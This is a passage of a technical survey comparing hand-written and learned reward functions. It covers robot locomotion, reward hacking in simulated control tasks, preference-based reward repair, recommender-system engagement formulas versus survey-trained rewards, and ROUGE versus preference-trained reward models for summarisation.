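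Two more volunteers worked on a goal with no measure of success, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The most common result was a trick in which the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, one volunteer passed over a robot that left the ground this way and chose one that tried to jump with both legs and failed. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before it jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from code written without a volunteer's guidance.

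Six rounds take 59 comparisons by the same count, whereas the learned backflip took 900. The tasks differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of the reduction. But people have to wait hours for the next videos, because every round trains new policies.

### Learned rewards on unusual gaits

Learned rewards do better in a more recent comparison. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compared LAPP, which trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between records of a robot's movements, with several systems that write reward code. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task was to make simulated four-legged robots move in a named gait, and a program scored how well their footfalls matched that gait, as a percentage.

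| Gait | Eureka's code | ROOT's code | LAPP's learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6 | 86.8 | 0.0 |
| Pace | 74.9 | 78.4 | 7.5 |
| Canter | 0.8 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Sideways crab-crawl | 1.8 | 47.7 | 31.2 |
| Spider-creep | 1.0 | 35.5 | 54.4 |

LAPP beats Eureka by a wide margin on the last three gaits and beats ROOT on the spider-creep. ROOT is the researchers' own system. Unlike Eureka, it uses a video model to describe what each policy did wrong, and its code-writing model can go back to any earlier attempt. Removing the record of earlier attempts reduced ROOT's average on those three gaits from 51.2% to 10.7%, and removing the video feedback as well reduced it to 1.9%. A code-writing model evidently needs good feedback on the result to produce an unusual gait.

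LAPP's score of zero on the trot calls for some caution because LAPP normally adds its learned reward to a hand-written one, and Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the hand-written part to test preferences alone. The scores also come from repeated trials of one selected policy per method, so another search might change the ranking.

### Whether this code counts as hand-specified

Eureka's reward code is hand-specified even though a language model wrote it, because it is a complete formula and the only judgment of behaviour that went into it was a programmed score.

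ICPL's code is harder to classify as hand-specified or learned, but it is best described as a learned reward in the form of readable code. In one run on the humanoid, GPT-4 raised the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first round of synthetic preferences. Fitting the weight to preference labels would have had the same kind of effect. Comparing ICPL with the networks therefore compares two ways of learning from preferences. The result shows that a language model's background knowledge can replace thousands of preference labels, though it doesn't show that people should stop collecting them.

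By this reasoning, an expert who watches a policy and then adjusts a weight is also fitting the reward to judgments of behaviour. But the expert's judgments are informal and unrecorded, so no one else can use them to refit or check the reward.

### Who judges the behaviour

Language models can take over much of the labour of writing reward code, but someone still has to decide which trained policy is best. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that judgement a model can also take over. The goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained drivers using video and driving data. After each of four rounds, one of the researchers wrote comments on the best driver. The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained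 with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

When a person wrote the comments, all ten runs produced a driver that stayed within GT Sophy's limits for collisions and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote them, only three runs stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. A few comments from a person therefore made a large difference, at least on the one track and car tested.

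GPT-4.1 judged pairs fairly well. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among those people. When it was given only video, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

The benchmark *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares six published methods for writing reward code, giving each the same training budget, then combines simple features of earlier methods into two new ones. The new methods took first and second place across 21 tasks. They differ only in how they rank candidate rewards. The winner uses the simulator's own reward, and the runner-up uses a vision-language model's rating of how well the policy completed the task.

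High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. Nine policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the simulator's reward for walking or crawling, but both human raters found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the simulator's hand-written reward was at fault. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

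Replacing that reward with people's judgments of videos would not reliably catch the problem. Raters' judgments of whether a policy had completed the task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on table-top manipulation tasks but at 0.36 on patient-care tasks, partly because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving model judges the measurements that matter for the task as well as images. Someone then has to know that force matters, just as they would to write a penalty for it.

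## Repairing a flawed written reward against learning one from scratch

A designer who finds a fault in a written reward usually edits the formula and trains again, as most practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues did. With preference labels, the designer can instead discard the formula and learn a reward from scratch, or keep it and learn only a correction. If most of the formula is right, the correction should need fewer labels than a whole new reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in 2025 on four simulated tasks in which policies badly exploit the written reward.

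### Four exploitable rewards

In each task, the policy trains on a proxy reward formula, and the researchers score it on a second, hidden formula, the "true" reward, which stands for the real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used three of the tasks to study reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The tomato task comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test worlds.

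| Task | What the proxy rewards | What it leaves out | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Good health and economic results | Political cost of restrictions | Keeps restrictions high even when infections are low |
| Dose insulin for a diabetic patient | Low spending on treatment | The patient's health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Merge self-driving cars onto a highway | High average speed of all vehicles | Time spent waiting to merge | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic never slows down |
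| Water tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Whether the plants got any water | Stays at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered |

Pan and colleagues originally set up the insulin task the other way round, with the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, because some patients can't afford the safest plan. Policies with larger neural networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even with fewer emergency visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swapped the two formulas, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the swapped version. The "true" reward in these tests is therefore also a formula that someone chose.

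### More capable policies exploit more

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained policies of different sizes on them. For five of the nine, larger networks ended up with less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. On the highway, for example, smaller networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars, but networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, this raised the average speed but made the average commute longer.

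Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward in the traffic task about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Most of these proxies looked reasonable beforehand. The proxy correlated positively with the true reward in nearly every case, and the only negative correlation was for average speed in the merging task. So a designer who checks a formula against ordinary behaviour can easily miss the problem.

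But four of the nine proxies caused no such drop. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points. The experiments included no learned rewards, so they don't show that written rewards are more fragile than learned ones. Ibarz and colleagues had already seen policies exploit learned reward models that were frozen.

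### Keeping the policy close to a known one

One remedy that needs no labels is to train on the flawed proxy but penalise the policy for straying from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of human driving. The KL penalty for language models does this by comparing the two policies' choices of action.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions isn't enough in longer tasks. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's blood sugar can end up far outside the healthy range. They therefore also tried penalising differences in the situations the policies reach. They proved that

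gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × D)]

Here c is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and D is the χ² divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose c is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 0.5. If D is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. If D is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

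The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

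Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in all four tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the best penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only 21%. In the tomato task, it scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy must have fallen short of the best possible. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best type and strength of penalty. The method also depends on having a decent base policy, since a heavy penalty keeps the result close to it.

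### How reward repair works

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, uses

repaired reward = written proxy + learned correction

The correction is a neural network that gives a number to every step. It starts at zero, and the method then repeats three operations:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and a separate reference policy several times each, and collect a preference label for every pairing of a run from one with a run from the other.
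3. Fit the correction again, using all the labels so far.

The reference policy can be mediocre because its purpose is to show, by contrast, what is wrong with the trained policy. In the insulin task, it imitates a handful of demonstrations by a simple automatic controller.

The fitting step first sorts the labelled pairs by whether the original proxy ranks them the same way as the judge. It then minimises

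loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over wrongly ranked pairs

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and g is the total correction for a run. The λ₁ term penalizes any correction to either run in a pair that the proxy ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the λ₂ term penalizes corrections to the better run only, so lowering the worse run's reward fixes the ranking with the smallest penalty.

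In an invented example, the cars block the ramp in run A, and the proxy total is 5. In run B they merge, and the proxy total is 3. The judge prefers B. Without a correction, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.13. Lowering A's total by 4 gives totals of 1 and 3, which raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. Raising B's total by 4 gives totals of 5 and 7 and the same preference loss, but adds a penalty of 16 × λ₂, so training lowers A's total instead.

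This choice affects what the policy tries next. Suppose the cars could also drive in another way, C, which nobody has compared yet and which has a proxy total of 4. If A falls to 1, C has the highest reward and the next policy tries it. If B rises to 7, the next policy copies the reference policy instead. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two penalties, this copying occurred in the tomato task, and results were lower and less stable in all four tasks.

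The method can also get stuck. If the judge prefers C to B, the proxy already ranks that pair correctly and the correction doesn't change. The method would then never try an even better way of driving that has a proxy total of 2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure. Repair works best when the written reward overvalues bad behaviour, and it is riskier when the reward undervalues the best behaviour. It still succeeded with several formulas that undervalued the best behaviour, although a tomato proxy that penalised visits to three of the nine plants needed more labels to fix.

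### Repair against the alternatives

The comparison included the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, two methods that learn a reward from scratch, and two other ways of learning a correction. Training on the true reward served as the ceiling. The main from-scratch method followed Christiano and colleagues and, like the repair method, could use runs from the reference policy.

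After two rounds of labels, repair outperformed every alternative by a wide margin in three tasks and tied with learning from scratch in traffic. Over the whole label budget, it matched or beat all the alternatives in every task. The penalty method did worse than repair even though the researchers again used the true reward to choose its settings.

Repairing a written reward still takes many labels, even if it takes fewer than learning one from scratch. Each round used 361 labels in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, so two pandemic rounds took 12,482. Each pandemic label compares two complete simulations of 192 days, which no person could do in the few seconds it takes to compare two short robot clips. But the 6,241 pairs in a round involve only 158 different simulations, so ranking or scoring the simulations might take much less work.

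Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first reported three training runs per method. A revised version of the paper added six more for each label-based method, making nine. With the extra runs, repair was significantly better than each of the other label-based methods in at least one round of every task except traffic, and none of them was significantly better than repair in any round once labelling had begun. A significant difference in one round out of several is a weak standard, but repair's average was also at least as high as every other method's from the second round onward. Outside the tomato task, the extra runs covered fewer rounds, so the evidence for later rounds still comes from three runs.

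The tomato task shows how learning from scratch can fail. The true reward counts each tomato once, on the first visit. After 1,800 labels, the from-scratch reward model had learned to reward entering a square with a tomato, so the policy stayed on one such square and kept collecting reward. The written proxy already counted each tomato only once. Its one mistake concerned the sprinkler, and correcting that was much easier than learning the whole reward.

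Repair needs a written reward with some useful content. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random neural network instead of a written reward, repair failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task, and they suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. The reference policy matters less, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the default.

All the labels were synthetic, with some random error. The competing methods all got the same kind of labels, which makes the comparison fair, but the simulated judge is unrealistically well informed. A real judge might overlook a political cost or misread a week of blood sugar readings. In the tomato task, results got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, which would, for example, lower the judge's accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%.

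A repaired reward can also fail again. When the researchers trained new policies on the final rewards for longer than during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. They recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding about capability, because labels can only correct exploits that some policy has already discovered.

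### Learned corrections for robot arms

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao and colleagues) also adds a learned correction to a written reward, but fits it with the ordinary preference loss and compares the policy's runs only with each other. The correction stays between −1 and 1 at each step. In two simulated tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on crude written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the correction, they succeeded every time, even when the written reward measured only the distance from the hand to the object.

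The written part also made the method less dependent on labels. When the researchers cut the labels from 5,000 to 500, success fell below 60% for PEBBLE, a method that learns from scratch, but stayed at 85% or more with a hand-written or GPT-5-written starting reward. Wrong labels did less damage too. In the button task with 10% of labels wrong, a second from-scratch method succeeded 16% of the time, while the hand-written reward plus correction succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 2% and 46%. Errors on this scale are realistic, judging by the raters in the Atari experiments.

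The researchers then trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels and ran them on a real Franka arm. The written part of the reward was again only the distance from the hand to the object. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Training steps | From scratch | Written part plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90 | 95 |
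| Pick up a cube and move it | 600,000 | 0 | 85 |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 800,000 | 0 | 95 |

With 400 human labels on a window-opening task, the correction also learned faster than PEBBLE, although seeing the true reward's totals on the screen may have helped the volunteers. In simulation, the benchmark's complete written reward did about as well as the corrected rewards, or better. The experiments therefore show that labels can supply what an incomplete written reward leaves out, but not that they outperform a complete one.

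A formula that rewards the wrong behavior can be a worse starting point than an incomplete one. For a walking task, GPT-5 wrote a formula that adds separate terms for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stands still can earn half the maximum reward. The benchmark's own formula multiplies posture by speed, so standing still earns much less. Learning with GPT-5's formula was slower than with a hand-written one that rewarded only staying upright, because the correction first had to cancel the reward for standing still.

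Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same kind of correction in the tomato task, where it failed. The policy kept heading for the sprinkler, so the labels compared only different routes to it. Routes that passed more tomatoes were preferred, so the correction raised the reward along those routes, and the policy never explored the other half of the grid. The researchers suspect that the method works on robot arms because the written rewards there already lead towards the goal.

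That can't be the whole explanation. The robot researchers also reversed the sign of a written reward to favour moving away from the goal, and the corrected policy still reached 100% on the button task, though it learned the door task more slowly than PEBBLE. The timing of the labels may also matter. The arm received new labels every 5,000 steps during training, whereas the tomato policy finished a full round of training on the flawed reward before anyone compared its runs.

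## Engagement formulas against learned satisfaction in recommender systems

In the repair experiments, a hidden formula represented the real goal, so researchers could measure how well each policy met it. A company that runs a video feed has no such formula. It wants people to be satisfied and to come back, but it mostly sees what they click, watch and share. Feeds therefore usually rank items by a hand-written formula that scores these actions, which the industry calls engagement. Several companies have tried learning the formula from data, or adding a term fitted to survey answers, and have compared the results on live traffic.

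### How a formula ranks a feed

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes how Facebook selects and ranks short videos. A lightweight model narrows the available videos to roughly 10 to 100. Other models predict how relevant each one is to the user, and the system scores the videos and sorts them by score.

The simplest formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Here is an invented example:

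score = 10 × chance of a click + predicted seconds of watching + w × chance of a reply

| Video | Click | Watching | Reply | Score if w = 300 | Score if w = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40 s | 0.01 | 48 | 51 |
| B | 0.5 | 20 s | 0.05 | 40 | 55 |

Video A ranks first with a weight of 300 on replies, but raising the weight to 600 puts video B first. The predictions stay the same, and the order changes when the weight passes 500.

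Engineers also use formulas that add weighted logarithms of the predictions or multiply predictions raised to different powers (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *xMTF*). Logarithms keep a large number, such as seconds of watching, from swamping a small one, such as the chance of a share. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, chose both the formula and its settings by watching how the live system performed.

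The ranking is only partly learned. Neural networks trained on past behaviour predict what a user will do, but people write the objective that uses those predictions. Even if the networks predicted every reply perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether a reply is worth 300 seconds of watching or 600.

### Learning the combination

One set of weights can't suit every user. He et al. report that new Kuaishou users follow creators at more than twice the normalised rate of the most active users, so a follow probably means something different for each group. One remedy is to keep the formula but let a trained model choose the weights, as *SaFRO* (2026), a video search system, does for each user and query. Cao et al. instead replaced the formula with a learned function. They compared the options in a simulator built from Kuaishou data, where simulated users leave once the videos stop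 satisfying them.

| How the system combines predictions | Watch time per session |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, same weights for everyone | 898 s |
| Weighted sum of logarithms, same weights for everyone | 931 s |
| Weighted sum of logarithms, weights chosen for each user | 1,195 s |
| Learned function | 1,280 s |
| Learned function without the monotonicity penalty | 733 s |

The third row shows the best of four methods. Choosing weights for each user, with an algorithm that also considers later behaviour, added 28% to watch time. Replacing the formula with a learned function added another 7%. The learned function was trained with a hand-written penalty that discourages the score from falling when one prediction rises and the others stay the same. Without that penalty (last row), it did worse than a plain weighted sum.

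Cao and colleagues trained the function to increase long-term feedback such as watch time. They still specified this goal by hand, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of pursuing it.

He et al. come closer to a learned reward. They train a network to score around 500 candidate videos together, partly from pairs of videos that the same user saw. Videos that got two positive actions, such as a like and a share, should rank above those that got one, and those above videos that got none. They fit the network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The ranking rule is written by hand, although the behaviour it ranks comes from users. The network also learns to match the orderings from the separate predictions.

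Both methods went through live tests at Kuaishou, as did *UniRec* (2026), which learns the combination at two stages of the ranking. Table cells with two figures show results from two parts of the app.

| Work | Replaced method | Test | Time spent | Retention or active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Hand-tuned formula | Two parts of the app | +1.39%, +1.20% | +0.20%, +0.13% |
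| Cao and colleagues | Formula with learned weights | 7 days, two equal groups | +0.83% | – |
| *UniRec* | Existing production method | 5% of traffic, nine weeks | +0.62% | +0.19% |

These effects are small in percentage terms, but Cao and colleagues say that a 0.1% change in daily watch time is statistically significant on their platform, and that their gain was among the year's largest. So learning the combination beats a well-tuned formula on time spent.

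It can also do damage that time spent doesn't show. In one version of He and colleagues' system, time in the app rose by 1.24% while follows fell by 7.9% and shares by 10.8%. The network had learned to favour videos with a high chance of a like or share per view, and such videos are often long. If a user has 20 seconds left, a 20-second video with a 0.8 chance of a like yields 0.8 expected likes, while a 5-second video with a 0.4 chance and a 10-second video with a 0.7 chance together yield 1.1 in 15 seconds. He and colleagues added a hand-written correction that divided each predicted chance by the predicted watch time, and follows and shares then rose slightly.

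### Rewards fitted to survey answers

All three systems still learn from people's behaviour. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, used survey answers in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. They analysed more than two million answers and found that people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

They then trained a recommender by reinforcement learning on

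reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

The second factor is the chance that the user would give a rating of 4 or 5, as estimated by a network trained on survey ratings from 1 to 5. Multiplying the engagement reward by this chance reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to multiply only when the estimated chance was above 0.75 and otherwise set the reward to zero. With this cut-off, an item with an engagement reward of 10 and a chance of 0.9 gets a reward of 9, while one with the same engagement reward and a chance of 0.7 gets zero instead of 7.

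This is the cleanest comparison of rewards in the area because the control group's recommender used the same basic algorithm with the engagement reward alone. The test ran for over a month on a fixed, randomly chosen share of users. In the peer-reviewed version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also report that likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although neither was part of the satisfaction model. The new reward trained only one of the components that propose candidates, and a separate model still made the final ranking, which may have limited the effect.

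Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, added survey answers to a Kuaishou ranker that already learned from behaviour. A small panel under the video asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". A separate part of the network learns from the answers and then adjusts the main ranking. The separation keeps the far larger volume of behavioural data from outweighing the answers.

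Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model fitted to survey answers about how well a video matches the user's interests. Meta kept its hand-written value formula and added the model's output as an input, which modestly boosts well-matched videos and demotes poor matches. Of the matches identified by the earlier hand-written rules for guessing interests, 48.3% were correct, compared with 63.2% for the learned model, which also found more of the true matches. The learned model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of survey used to score it.

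| Work | Live test | Engagement | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | Over a month | +0.23% (satisfied engagement) | +0.48% | −1.89% |
| Li and colleagues | 5.1% of main traffic, 7 days | +0.40%, +0.34% (time in app) | +0.93%, +0.53% | −0.65%, −1.13% |
| Meta | Over 10 million users | +5.2% (total engagement) | +5.4% | −6.84% |

The rows use different questions, baselines and definitions of engagement, so they don't show that Meta's method is ten times better. In every row, though, adding survey answers improved later survey answers without reducing engagement. All three systems kept engagement in their objectives, so the results support adding a learned term to a behavioural reward but provide little evidence about replacing that reward.

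### A reward learned from user histories

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, trained on a learned reward alone. They wanted people to visit more often and stay longer, but it is hard to tell how much any single recommendation contributes to that. They proposed showing a judge two stretches of user history and asking which looks healthier. The judge should prefer a user who becomes steadily more active to one who drifts away. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula then scores each recommendation.

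In the experiment, a program compared user histories. It gave each visit a level from 0 to 5 by dividing the visit's length by the user's average and rounding down. For someone who averages 10 requests for recommendations per visit, a visit with 25 requests gets a 2 and one with 8 gets a 0. The program added up the levels over 100 requests from each history and labeled the history with the higher total as preferred. The reward model learned from 20,000 of these synthetic labels.

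Xue and colleagues tested PrefRec only on records from about 100,000 users. They held back a fifth of the data and estimated how a new policy would have done by giving more weight to recorded visits that it would probably have produced. PrefRec scored 0.42 on visit length, compared with 0.35 for the best of seven other methods, and 1.77 on visit frequency, compared with 1.14.

Those gaps don't show that a learned reward beats a written one, because the other methods also ran without explicit rewards. The paper treats one of them, DDPG, as PrefRec without some of its training techniques. To compare the two kinds of reward, the experiment would have needed a policy trained directly on the levels the program had already calculated. Xue and colleagues argue that a reward given only at the end of a visit would be too sparse to learn from, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The final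 scores use the same levels, so they measure progress towards a written engagement goal, not satisfaction.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Around that time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

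Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18). The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24).

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each user. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to the user's answer and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They used the answers directly, without training a reward model or policy on them, and did not show users the resulting feed. It therefore shows what a ranking could achieve with every answer already available, whereas a real system would have to predict the answers for unrated tweets.

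The alternative feed had less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. When Milli and colleagues added a simple written rule to users' answers, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply without skewing the feed further towards the reader's own side.

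The pool of tweets was very small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. Users might welcome polite tweets from political opponents if the pool contained more of them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) have since studied the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They examined which human values posts express and which posts the algorithm promotes, and they attribute the mismatch between the promoted values and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself.

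### What a live test counts

Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking than with the chronological feed, so a live test that measures time favours the engagement formula. If the test had measured users' stated opinions of political tweets, the chronological feed would have won. Most of the live tests above measure time spent or retention, so they have the same problem of scoring both sides by the written reward.

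Survey-trained rewards also raised engagement, despite this expected disadvantage. Satisfied users may come back more often. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey predictions in ranking can improve retention. Selection could also explain the result, since companies ran and published all these live tests and might never have launched or published a model that made people happier but cut their watch time.

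Retention is a better measure than time spent because it reflects a later decision to return. But people can return out of habit, and a seven-day test gives them little time to grow tired of a feed.

Christakopoulou and colleagues had too few real survey answers to rely on, so their main outcome measure combined engagement and survey answers predicted by a second model. This model had different inputs and a different design from the one in the reward, but errors in the surveys could affect both. The researchers suspect that one of their design choices worked better because it resembled the way they had trained the second model. The real answers changed in the same direction, and that change is stronger evidence.

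### Few answers, from some of the users

Behavioural data cover every view but measure satisfaction only indirectly, while direct survey answers are rare. At Kuaishou, about 0.5% of views come with a questionnaire, and users click fewer than 2% of those, which leaves fewer than 100 answers per million views. Christakopoulou and colleagues also had a response rate of about 2%, so a neural network estimated nearly all the satisfaction values in their reward.

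The survey answers are also a biased sample. Most ratings in the Google data were high, possibly because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. A model can then look accurate by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. To counter this, the researchers gave unfavourable answers three or five times the weight in training and corrected the predictions afterwards, though too much weight made the model less accurate. Meta reweights its answers to correct for who receives a survey and who responds. Such weights can only correct for differences the company can observe, and it may not be able to observe who is annoyed by surveys.

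Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video. That makes the answers better informed, but users who swipe away immediately can't answer "dissatisfied". The engagement formula does include those swipes, as very short watch times.

A satisfaction model may also learn more about the user than about the video. In Christakopoulou and colleagues' tests, a model given only the user's history and context predicted answers as well as one given only the item and how long the user had spent on it. A model given all of this information did better than either. Knowing that someone tends to give high ratings helps predict their next answer, but it doesn't help choose between two videos for them.

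Li and colleagues compared their questionnaire responses with behaviour. Users who answered "satisfied" had engaged with that video more than they usually did, and those who answered "dissatisfied" had engaged less. This agreement shows that people weren't answering at random. It doesn't show that the answers are right when they contradict behaviour, which is when a survey adds information the engagement formula lacks.

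## Text formulas against preference-trained reward models

Readers can easily say which of two summaries they prefer, but no program can measure a summary's quality directly. Before reward models became common, researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning scored the output against a reference, a text someone had already written for the same input. Later experiments tried formulas that count words or penalise repetition. Text formulas lost badly to learned rewards in summarisation, but several later experiments on general questions and instructions ended close to a tie.

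### Word overlap in summaries

The usual formula for summaries is ROUGE, which counts how many words or short word sequences from the reference also appear in the output. If the reference is "the court rejected the appeal", the false summary "the court accepted the appeal" scores 0.8 because it contains four of the reference's five words, while the true summary "judges turned the appeal down" contains only two and scores 0.4.

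*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. ROUGE ranks summarisation systems well when averaged over many articles, but for individual summaries its rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version. A neural network fitted to the same ratings reached 0.51 on summaries held back from its training, without needing a reference summary. ROUGE's weak correlation on individual summaries matters because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens each output according to that output's own score.

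They then trained the same summariser twice, once mainly on a version of ROUGE and once on the learned reward. Three people rated the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 1.75 for ROUGE and 2.20 for the learned reward, which won on 75% of the articles and lost on 15%. The summariser trained on ROUGE still had the higher ROUGE scores, so anyone choosing between the two by ROUGE would have picked the one people liked less. The test was small, and the summariser trained on the learned reward also had an extra rule that stopped it from writing too much.

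OpenAI's larger experiment tested the reward separately from the training algorithm. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a fixed model and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing by ROUGE did significantly worse than choosing by any of three reward models. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE and at a much lower level. Reward models can be over-optimised too. Heavy training against an early version made summaries worse, an effect that later work measured in detail.

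ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched human labellers' preferences on about 57% of summary pairs from models trained only to imitate reference summaries, but on about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

The references were part of the problem. Even the smaller model trained on human feedback wrote summaries that people preferred to the references 61% of the time. ROUGE gives its top score to an exact copy of the reference, so it can't score a better summary above the reference. In the news dataset that Böhm and colleagues used, labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. In 20 cases where that preference was strong, 13 references left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 added information that wasn't in the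 article.

### Rewarding length alone

The reward models had their own weakness, a bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by editing it and made it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. The task's limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) per summary reduced the effect of this bias. After a statistical correction for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, a drop of around five points.

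Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied longer answers, where length has more room to matter. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. One had human judgments of answers to general questions, one used upvotes on technical answers, and one had synthetic preferences between replies in a conversation. For each set they trained one policy on a reward model and another on a formula that looks only at length:

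R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For the general questions, the target was 156 tokens. An answer that is a quarter too short (117 tokens) or a quarter too long (195 tokens) earns 0.75. The formula gives a correct answer the same reward as nonsense of the same length.

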